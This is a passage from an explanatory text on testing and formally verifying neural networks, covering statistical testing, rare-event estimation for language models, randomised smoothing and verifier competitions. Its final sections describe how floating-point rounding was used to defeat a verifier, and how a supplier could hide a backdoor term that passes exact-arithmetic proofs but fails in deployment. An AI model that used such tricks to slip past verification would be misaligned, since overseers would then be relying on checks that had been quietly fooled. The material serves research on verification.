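Software researchers have largely agreed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) drew a similar limit for software that needs ultra-high dependability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, acknowledges the difficulty but still "highly recommends" probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, where such testing is hardest to do.

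Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same arithmetic to automated cars. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars cause no more deaths per mile, the cars would have to drive $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. Strictly, the count restarts whenever the maker changes the software.

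### Prior evidence, proxy events and accelerated testing

Bayesian statistics can combine test results with what engineers already know from the design, the results for earlier versions and any proofs about components, but the conclusion can depend almost entirely on their prior assumptions. Suppose an engineer thinks there is an even chance that a network never fails within its domain, and it then passes 1,000 tests. If she assumed that a fallible network's failure probability was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, she should now be 99.9% sure that this one never fails. If she instead assumed that a fallible network would fail on one in a million inputs, she should still be only about 50% sure. Passing 1,000 tests is strong evidence against a high failure rate, but it does little to distinguish a network that never fails from one that fails very rarely.

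A uniform prior, under which every value of $p$ is equally likely, doesn't help much either. After $n$ tests without a failure, the probability that the next $n$ will also pass is $(n+1)/(2n+1)$, or about one half.

Testers can also count proxy events, such as near misses or hard braking, that happen more often than deaths. Estimating the rate of an event 100 times as common takes only a hundredth of the mileage. But the tester has to know how many near misses correspond to one death, and the ratio for human drivers may not hold for software. For example, a car that keeps a cautious distance could have almost no near misses but still drive at full speed into a kind of obstacle that its network does not recognise.

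Accelerated testing works better for neural networks than it did for flight control. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, 16 days of testing can demonstrate a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over ten hours. Their flight-control example receives ten inputs a second, so at the same testing speed it needs over a million years. They expected accelerated testing to help real-time systems little, because these usually use the full capacity of their computers. An image network can run on many processors at once, and a single processor that handles 1,000 images a second can test three billion images in 35 days.

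That would still be too few for an aviation-style requirement. By Butler and Finelli's calculation, a system that processes ten inputs a second may fail on at most $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ of them to keep its probability of failure over ten hours within $10^{-9}$. Showing this by the rule of three requires about $10^{15}$ images, which would take 34,000 years on that processor or three and a half years on 10,000 of them. A large data centre could do this, but nobody has $10^{15}$ independent, realistic road scenes with known answers.

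Testers can also accelerate a test by making hard cases more common. In importance sampling, the tester draws inputs from a distribution $Q$ in which failures are frequent and corrects for the distortion with weights:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{s(x_i) \ge 0\}\,\frac{D(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

In importance sampling, if visibility below 60 metres occurs in one hour out of 10,000 but makes up half the test, each such image gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Zhao and colleagues used the technique in 2016 to evaluate how safely automated vehicles change lanes, in a study cited by *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020). It works well when the tester knows roughly where the failures lie, but the tester usually doesn't when thousands of pixels can vary. Webb and colleagues rejected importance sampling because it performs poorly with so many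 dimensions.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting finds the failures by degrees. It dates from a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris on particle transmission. The idea is to replace one very rare event with a chain of fairly common ones. The tester sets levels $-\infty = L_0 < L_1 < \dots < L_K = 0$ for the property function, and the failure probability becomes a product:

$$P(s(X) \ge 0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P\big(s(X) \ge L_k \,\big|\, s(X) \ge L_{k-1}\big)$$

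Webb and colleagues used the adaptive version, in which the algorithm chooses the levels as it runs. With their usual settings, it works as follows.

1. Draw 10,000 perturbed inputs from the input model and compute $s$ for each.
2. Set the next level so that the tenth of the inputs closest to failure lies above it. This contributes a factor of 0.1.
3. Discard the other nine tenths and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again.
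4. Move every copy by a series of small random steps, up to 1,000 of them, and refuse any step that falls below the current level. A standard acceptance rule, called Metropolis–Hastings, keeps the copies distributed as the input model requires.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the factors.

If the algorithm takes seven steps of 0.1 and 40% of the inputs fail in the last round, the estimate is $0.1^7 \times 0.4 = 4 \times 10^{-8}$. The loop would never end if no failure existed, so Webb and colleagues stop it and report zero once the running estimate drops below a chosen minimum.

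The algorithm needs far fewer runs of the network than direct sampling. For a failure probability of one in a billion, it needs nine factors of 0.1. Estimating each from 10,000 independent inputs would give a relative error of 3% per factor and about 9% for their product. With 1,000 steps per copy, this takes roughly 80 million runs, while direct sampling needs 100 billion for similar precision. Actual errors are larger because copies of the same survivor remain alike for a while.

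Webb and colleagues compared the two methods on networks of increasing size. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and the CIFAR sets contain small colour photographs.

| Network | Direct sampling | Multilevel splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts whether two cars will collide; 6 inputs | 10 billion samples, about 3 minutes | About 3 seconds |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers; two hidden layers of 256 units | 5 billion samples, about 20 minutes | A few minutes |
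| CIFAR-100 classifier; about 2 million parameters | 5 million samples, about an hour | 5 to 15 minutes |

The estimates from splitting and direct sampling agreed closely where failures were common enough for direct sampling to work. The collision network is small enough for exact verification, which had already shown that 172 of 500 properties could fail and the other 328 could not. Splitting classified all 500 correctly, but direct sampling found no failure for eight of the 172, despite its ten billion samples.

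For a larger MNIST network, Webb and colleagues compared splitting with a certification method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, which proves some images robust but cannot decide others. The share proved robust is a lower bound on the true share of robust images, and the share for which splitting finds no appreciable failure probability is an upper bound. Certification, unlike splitting, ran out of memory for the larger perturbations. The network was trained to be robust to pixel changes of up to 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Splitting showed that its robustness to changes of 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the data, which a yes-or-no verdict would have hidden.

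In that experiment the algorithm tracked probabilities down to $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$. Such a probability is the share of a mathematically defined set of noise patterns on which the network fails. It can't be used to estimate how often a car will crash, because the chance that the input model misses something about real roads is far greater.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) reports that Norden and colleagues used splitting in 2019 to estimate how often an automated driving policy fails. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turns rare-event simulation into a pass-or-fail test. In the 2025 ISO/IEC draft's summary of this approach, a network counts as locally robust if its estimated failure probability is below a critical level. As with the draft's other thresholds,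 assessors set this level beforehand and compare only the estimate with it.

The draft also warns that these methods are not sound, although they can explore the whole input space and produce counterexamples. Any failure that splitting finds is real, and running the network on that input confirms it. A result of zero is evidence of robustness but not proof, because the algorithm searches for failures by following increases in $s$. It can miss a failure if $s$ does not rise nearby, such as a small trigger pattern that flips the answer while every near variant leaves the scores unchanged. An attacker can also look for inputs that would almost never occur by chance. Webb and colleagues accept that their measure may be the wrong one when there is an effective adversary, since the distance to the nearest counterexample then matters more than how common counterexamples are.

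### Rare behaviours of language models

For a language model, a rare failure might be one harmful answer among millions of requests. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied a simplified version of this problem: how often a small model, given texts from a fixed distribution, would rank a particular token (a word or part of a word) first, when this happens too rarely for random sampling to measure. The paper compared importance sampling, which searches for texts that trigger the token, with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal values on ordinary texts. Importance sampling did better, and both beat random sampling.

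In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$ and found that importance sampling often fails for the rarest tokens. The search finds no triggering text, so the estimate is zero. Splitting is hard to apply to text because a sentence cannot change by a tiny amount. They therefore apply it to the activations, the numbers the network computes just before it chooses a token, which can vary smoothly. This requires a fitted distribution of activations in place of the true one, and any mismatch between them biases the estimate.

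Parulekar and Liu's results depend on how estimates are scored. If the true probability is one in a million, estimates of zero and two in a million have the same squared error, but an estimate of zero implies that the failure cannot happen. They devised a scoring rule that stays finite for an estimate of zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. When both errors count about equally, splitting beat the best alternative method on models with one and four layers and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. When underestimates count much more, the alternative can score better because it tends to overestimate, so a safety auditor might reasonably prefer it even though it is less accurate. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and it is unclear whether the ranking would hold for a commercial model.

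A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each request an elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A request that the model refused in every test may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. Their forecast extrapolates from the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test set to the highest in a larger set of requests. The team, most of whom were based at Anthropic, worked with the company's commercial models.

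Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability exceeded by only one request in $n$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that $-\log(-\log Q(n))$ often increases linearly with $\log n$. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest values in the test. When $Q$ is written as a power of 10, each tenfold increase in requests shrinks the exponent by the same factor. Suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third, so the forecast is $10^{-2.7}$ (about 1 in 500) for 10,000 requests and $10^{-1.8}$ (about 1 in 60) for 100,000.

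Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and held most of them back to check the forecasts. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

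Small risks can also add up over many requests. If each of 500,000 requests has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, no single request would look alarming in a test, but the chance of at least one harmful answer is $1-(1-10^{-5})^{500{,}000}$, or 99.3%.

The forecasts extend over at most three orders of magnitude, because checking them against billions of requests would have cost too much. They also depend on users sending the same kinds of requests as the testers did. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users' requests differ, and they note that attackers may adapt their requests to the model. If someone finds a new way of phrasing a request, the distribution of requests changes, and this change can't be detected from a line fitted to the old distribution.

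### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses random samples to obtain a guarantee against *every* perturbation up to a certain size, including deliberate ones. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible version for Gaussian noise, in which a bell curve of width $\sigma$ governs the change to each pixel value. The smoothed classifier $g$ gives the most common answer of the original network $f$ to the noisy copies:

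$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose $f$ says "stop sign" for at least a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies of an image, where $p_A$ is more than half. An attacker now shifts the image by $\delta$. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but for a small shift the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so "stop sign" cannot lose too many votes. Cohen and colleagues work out which network would lose the most. It is one whose boundary between the two answers is a flat plane at right angles to the shift. Even this network still says "stop sign" with probability

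$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. This probability stays above one half as long as

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

The argument so far is a proof and holds for any network. The statistical part is estimating $p_A$. The tester runs the network on, say, 100,000 noisy copies and calculates a lower confidence bound. Suppose that $\sigma$ is 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and that the network classifies 99,000 copies as "stop sign". At 99.9% confidence, $p_A$ is at least 0.989. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.989)$ is 2.29, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.15. An attacker with a budget of 1.0 could change one pixel value from black to white, or 100 values by 25 of the 255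 levels, and $g$ would still return "stop sign". The certificate can be wrong only if the calculated bound is above the true $p_A$, which happens at most once in 1,000 such procedures. For 500 images, the expected number of false certificates is therefore at most 0.5.

The zero-failure bound limits the radius. If all $n$ copies agree, rearranging that bound gives $\alpha^{1/n}$ as the best lower bound on $p_A$. With 100,000 copies at 99.9% confidence, the radius cannot exceed about $3.8\sigma$, even for a network that makes no errors. A thousand times as many copies would raise the limit only to about $5.3\sigma$.

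Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, when no other certified defence had worked on it. Each certificate took 110 seconds. At a radius of 0.5, the smoothed network classified 49% of the test images correctly with a certificate, and its ordinary accuracy was 67%. At a radius of 3.0, these figures fell to 12% and 44%, because extending the guarantee requires more noise, which also obscures the image. The certificate covers the smoothed network $g$, not the original network, so the car also has to run many noisy copies of each image while driving. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the system gave no answer for 12% of images.

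In smoothing, the designer chooses the noise, so the guarantee does not require real perturbations to look Gaussian. However, the choice of noise determines which perturbations the guarantee covers. Gaussian noise protects against changes with a small sum of squares, but fog changes every pixel. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a faint haze that brightens every value by 10 of 255 levels has a size of 15, about thirteen times the radius in the example.

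## Proving robustness with formal methods

Formal verification uses a program called a verifier to search for a proof, based on the network's weights, that a property holds for every input in a set. The proof requires no random samples and applies to the network itself, whereas a smoothing certificate relies on samples and applies to a noisy version of the network.

### Proof, counterexample or no answer

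To set up the problem, an engineer specifies a network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a limit on the output. The verifier then tries to determine whether

$$f(x) > 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

For the stop-sign camera, $f(x)$ could be the score for "stop sign" minus the highest score for any other label, and $X$ could contain the permitted variations of one photograph.

The verifier may find a proof, find a counterexample, or return an inconclusive result. A counterexample is an input in $X$ that breaks the limit, and anyone can check it by running the network on it. The result is inconclusive if the verifier runs out of time or its estimates are too rough to settle the matter. This is not evidence of a fault, since the property may be true but too hard for that verifier to prove.

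A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. Soundness is easy to achieve on its own, because a program that always answered "inconclusive" would be sound. A *complete* verifier always reaches a verdict if it has enough time. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) uses the word in this sense, saying that a complete method either proves the property or produces a counterexample. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines it more loosely, as returning "true" whenever the property is true. By that definition, a program that attacks the network for a minute and declares it safe if it finds no counterexample is complete, though not sound. A buyer who reads that a tool is "complete" should therefore also ask whether it is sound.

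The developers of PyRAT, a French verifier, state in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that its bounds always contain the true outputs and that, for one common type of network, it always reaches an answer eventually.

### A network small enough to check by hand

That common type consists of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Here is an invented network with two of them:

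$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

At the input (0.5, 0.5), the output $y$ is 1. Suppose each coordinate may vary by up to $\varepsilon$ and $y$ must stay above 0.

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, calculates the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity in turn, from the inputs to the output.

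| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| $h_1$ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.4 | −0.6 to 0.6 |
| $h_2$ | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.6 |
| Lower bound on $y$ | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 | 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8 |
| True minimum of $y$ | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

At ε = 0.1, $y$ is at least 0.4, which proves the property. At ε = 0.2, the lower bound of −0.2 is inconclusive, because $y$ may never get that low. In this case it can't, because the bound combines the smallest $h_1$, which requires $x_1$ to be 0.3, with the largest $h_2$, which requires $x_1$ to be 0.7.

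Splitting the problem by the sign of $x_1 - x_2$ settles it:

- If $x_1 \le x_2$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $y = x_1 + x_2$, which is at least 0.6.
- If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$ and $y = (x_1 + x_2) - 2(x_1 - x_2) = 3x_2 - x_1$, which is at least 3 × 0.3 − 0.7 = 0.2.

Every input falls into one of the two cases, so $y$ is at least 0.2 and the property holds. The split works only because we simplified the formula before putting in the numbers. Applying interval arithmetic step by step to the second case would give a lower bound of −0.2 again.

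At ε = 0.3, the second formula gives 3 × 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.2 at the point (0.8, 0.2). Running the network there gives $h_1 = 1$, $h_2 = 0.6$ and $y = -0.2$, so the point is a counterexample. In general the lowest output is $1 - 4\varepsilon$, so the property holds for every ε below 0.25. Interval arithmetic alone can prove it only for ε below 1/6.

### Searching with a solver

In each half of the split, the network became a linear formula. The same happens in any ReLU network once we know which units receive a positive input and which a negative one. But if $k$ units can go either way, there can be as many as $2^k$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$ for 300 units. The verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case, and verifiers differ mainly in how they avoid checking most of the combinations.

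*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a list of constraints or shows that none exist. The engineer gives it the network's equations, the input limits and the *opposite* of the desired property, which here is $y \le 0$. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property is proved.

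Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear constraints. Because ReLUs are not linear, Reluplex temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input and repairs the inconsistency later (*Conv-Reluplex*, 2026). In the small network at ε = 0.3, the search might begin at (0.5, 0.5) with $h_2$ set to its upper limit of 0.6. Then $y$ is −0.2, as required, but $h_2$ should be 0 because $x_1 - x_2$ is 0. The solver can repair this by raising $x_1 - x_2$ to 0.6, which leads to the counterexample (0.8, 0.2). At ε = 0.2 no repair succeeds, but the solver can split on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$ and rule out both cases. The method is practical because in many cases the solver finds an answer without splitting.

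Mixed-integer programming instead asks for the lowest possible output. Each undecided ReLU gets a switch $a$ that is either 0 or 1. If $z = x_1 - x_2$ lies between −0.4 and 0.4, the constraints are

$$h_2 \ge 0, \qquad h_2 \ge z, \qquad h_2 \le 0.4a, \qquad h_2 \le z + 0.4(1-a)$$

With $a = 1$ they force $h_2 = z$, and with $a = 0$ they force $h_2 = 0$. A general-purpose optimiser then minimises $y$ over all inputs and switches. At ε = 0.2 the minimum is 0.2, which proves robustness because it is positive. If the minimum is zero or less, the optimiser also returns the input that produces it, which is a counterexample.

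### Abstract interpretation and bound propagation

Abstract interpretation comes from the analysis of ordinary software. The verifier passes a set of inputs through the network at once, using a shape at each layer that contains every value the layer could produce. This makes the method sound, but the shape may also contain impossible values, so the result can be inconclusive. In the simplest form, interval arithmetic, the shape is a box.

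A zonotope is a better shape because it records that different quantities depend on the same inputs. For ε = 0.2, write $x_1 = 0.5 + 0.2e_1$ and $x_2 = 0.5 + 0.2e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ can be anything between −1 and 1. For $z$ between −0.4 and 0.4, the ReLU curve lies between the lines $0.5z$ and $0.5z + 0.2$, so $h_2 = 0.5z + 0.1 + 0.1e_3$ for some new term $e_3$ between −1 and 1. Substituting gives

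$$y = 0.8 + 0.4e_2 - 0.2e_3 \ge 0.2$$

The term $e_1$ has cancelled out, so the contradiction over $x_1$ that spoiled the interval bound cannot arise.

Bound propagation needs only the upper of the two lines here. Since $h_2 \le 0.5z + 0.2$, the output is at least $(x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) - 0.4 = 2x_2 - 0.4$, which is again at least 0.2. If the switch in mixed-integer programming may take fractional values, adding the two upper limits on $h_2$ and halving the result gives the same line.

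These linear bounds happen to be exact for the small network. In a deep network, every undecided ReLU adds some slack, which later layers can amplify until the bound is useless. The usual remedy is branch and bound, in which the verifier calculates a bound, splits the problem if the bound is inconclusive, and repeats the process on each part. It stops when it has proved robustness on every part, found a counterexample or run out of time. Bound propagation is simple arithmetic, so a graphics processor can bound many parts at once.

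The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these ideas. It adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds and includes the conditions from each split in the next calculation. It won the latest edition of an annual contest, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

### The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

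Much of the field grew out of one case study, ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its prototype used 45 neural networks to issue turn advisories. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It takes five numbers that describe the state of the aircraft and scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check properties of these networks, which were about ten times as large as any that earlier techniques could handle. A property might require that the system advise a strong right turn whenever another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. It therefore covers a whole region of possible encounters, rather than small variations on a single photograph or recorded flight. Because the five inputs have a physical meaning, a pilot could read the specification and judge whether it makes sense, which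 would be much harder with a list of a hundred thousand pixel ranges.

Researchers have since settled on ten properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 problems. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, each tool had 116 seconds per problem, and three tools solved all 186, often in a few seconds each. They proved that the property held in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47.

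### What verifiers can solve in 2026

VNN-COMP 2026 tested 13 tools on 3,373 problems in its main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. PyRAT came third with 2,679.

Ladner and colleagues also included a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which attacks the network, tries linear bounds once and never splits the problem. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs. Finding a violation is often easy, and most of the extra work in a modern verifier goes into proving that none exists.

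The results for α,β-CROWN on some of the benchmarks show that difficulty depends only partly on size:

| Benchmark | Parameters in each network | Inputs that can vary | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters for chatbot messages | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
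| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The largest network, VGG-16, was not hard to verify, partly because some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers have a two-thousandth of its parameters but were much harder to verify. Their designers had already removed the images that a basic method could verify and those for which an attack found a counterexample. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

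The way a network is written can affect how hard it is to verify. One benchmark, ReluSplitter, makes the same property harder to prove by rewriting a network to contain more ReLUs whose input sign can vary, without changing the function the network computes.

The winner's overall figure of 94% describes this collection of problems and can't be read as the chance of success on a new network. Almost a third of the problems come from the chatbot filters, which are tiny, and without them the winner's share falls to 91%. The tool developers also vote on which benchmarks enter the main track. Commercial language models are far larger than any network in the competition.

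The traffic-sign results are the closest to the stop-sign camera. Researchers in Timisoara trained three compact networks on German road signs, with accuracies of 82% to 96%. They chose three test images for each network and allowed every pixel value to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15. Despite the networks' high accuracy on ordinary images, no tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. The networks use binary weights to save energy, so their failures may not be typical of other designs.

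Engineers can train a network to make its robustness easier to prove, but this usually lowers its accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers this way and gave the verifier α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds to check each test image. His compact network for small photographs classified 83.5% of 10,000 test images correctly, and was both correct and provably robust to pixel changes of up to 2/255 on 66.0% of the 10,000. A version trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly and was both correct and provably robust on 35.5%. Across all six networks, 5% of the 60,000 checks ran out of time.

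The 66.0% is "certified accuracy", the share of test images that have a certificate. Each certificate is a proof about one image, but the share is an estimate for new photographs of the same kind, with a 95% interval of about one percentage point either way.

### Wrong verdicts

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it. In VNN-COMP, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 150. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong:

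| Tool | Answers counted as wrong |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |
| CORA | 1 |

These counts combine false proofs with claimed violations that lacked a valid counterexample. False proofs are much worse for safety because they can go unnoticed, while an invalid counterexample shows up as soon as someone runs the network on it. Agate's total comes partly from a late bug that corrupted the counterexamples it submitted.

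The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they accept a tool's claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. The table therefore gives a minimum number of wrong answers. ACT, for example, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner, and received full marks. Those claims may well have been right, but the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all problems with a known counterexample, so the contest had little chance of exposing a mistake. On another benchmark, ACT gave a wrong or unsupported answer for seven of the eight false properties.

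Two benchmarks address this weakness. SAT ReLU consists of networks that encode logic puzzles with known answers, and SoundnessBench contains counterexamples deliberately hidden from the usual attacks. The winner gave only one wrong answer, on SoundnessBench, where NeuralSAT gave eight.

SobolBox uses sampling in place of proof. It samples a network's outputs, searches for extreme values and declares the property proved if none of the values it finds breaks the limit. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound, meaning that they can be wrong. On two benchmarks with only two and four inputs, all its answers were right. On another, with image generators controlled by five inputs, two of its 21 answers were wrong.

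Assessors can reduce the risk by running several verifiers, which may also solve more problems. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that, in the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many problems that the other did not. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

### Small neighbourhoods and real fog

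Even a correct proof may cover the wrong set of inputs. Most image benchmarks let each pixel change independently by only a few of its 255 brightness levels, which is too little to represent fog. Enlarging the set does not help, because a set that lets every pixel change by 100 levels includes not only foggy photographs but also images in which the sign is blurred beyond recognition or replaced by another, and no useful detector could pass on all of them.

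A better approach is to describe the fog itself. A crude formula mixes each pixel value $x$ with white, where $t$ is the density of the haze:

$$x' = (1-t)\,x + t$$

In the earlier small network, $y$ is 0.1 at the input (0.8, 0.3). If the two values may vary independently, a change of 0.03 in each can break the property, because (0.83, 0.27) gives $y = -0.02$. Under the haze formula, $y$ becomes $0.1 + 1.9t$, which is positive for every density from 0 to 1. At $t = 0.5$, the property still provably holds even though the second value has risen from 0.3 to 0.65, a change more than ten times as large.

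Two of the VNN-COMP benchmarks use this idea. One attaches a network that slants handwritten digits to the network that classifies them, so that the verifier varies the slant instead of the pixels. Six tools solved all 72 problems, proving robustness in 64 and finding counterexamples in 8. But the proofs cover only the slanted digits that the first network can generate, and real handwriting can slant in ways that network never learned.

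The other benchmark, MetaRoom, concerns small indoor movements of a robot's camera. Its designers calculated the range of values each pixel could take during each movement, and the best tools proved 93 of 100 properties. The movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree, much smaller than those of a camera on a robot driving across a room.

Text raises a similar problem. For the chatbot filters, the designers generated rewordings of a sentence, turned each into a list of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them all. A proof covers every point in the box, but an unusual rewording may fall outside it. Some of the 662 counterexamples may also be points that no sentence would produce. The proofs don't cover the much larger language model that turns sentences into numbers.

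A verifier could prove that small errors in a patient's temperature or blood pressure do not change the output of a sepsis alarm. But when the alarm moves from a hospital in Michigan to one in Oregon, the mix of patients changes, as do the tests doctors order and the way clerks record the results. There isn't even a crude formula for the set of possible changes, and it's unclear how anyone would write one, so the new hospital still needs data from its own patients.

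Formal methods are most useful where the inputs are few and have physical meaning. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts, a type of function that may need certification. Some of the required properties are simple rules, such as an expected range of remaining life for a given range of sensor readings. Seven tools settled all 62 problems. Other teams contributed controllers for which the verifier must prove stability or safety over a whole region of states.

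Robustness in this sense doesn't require the answer to be correct. If the detector mistakes a stop sign for an advertisement, a verifier can prove that it will make the same mistake on every similar image. Engineers need labelled data to know whether the detector classified the original image correctly.

### The network on paper and the network in the car

The proofs above treat weights and inputs as exact numbers. Real networks use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. The computer rounds after each step, so the order of the steps can affect the result. In a common 32-bit format, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0, because $2^{24} + 1$ has one digit too many and the computer rounds it to $2^{24}$. If the computer does the subtraction first, it gets 1.

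Jia and Rinard used such errors to defeat MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They took image classifiers that other researchers' methods had made robust to attack and worked in three steps.

1. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify still certified it but would no longer certify a version darker by less than one part in ten million. The certified image was then almost exactly at the limit of the network's robustness.
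2. They used the verifier to find the image in the certified neighbourhood on which the network came closest to changing its answer.
3. They altered small patches of that image by tiny random amounts until the network, as it actually ran, gave a different answer.

The final image lay inside the neighbourhood that MIPVerify had certified as safe. Different software routines for the same network round numbers differently, so each routine needed its own images.

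These failures occur where the proof has almost no margin, and an ordinary photograph is unlikely to land there by chance. Requiring the output to stay above 0.001 instead of 0 would help against accidental rounding, but it is a guarantee only if the rounding error is also proven to stay below 0.001. Jia and Rinard reject ad hoc fixes and want verifiers to account for their own arithmetic and that of the deployed network.

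A margin is no protection against a supplier who builds the network to deceive. Suppose the supplier of the small network changes its last step to

$$y = h_1 - 2h_2 - 5(1 - t), \qquad t = (2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24}$$

In exact arithmetic, $t$ is 1 and the new term disappears, so every proof above still holds. In 32-bit arithmetic, $t$ is 0, the output drops by 5, and the property fails for every input in the table. In 64-bit arithmetic, the network behaves normally.

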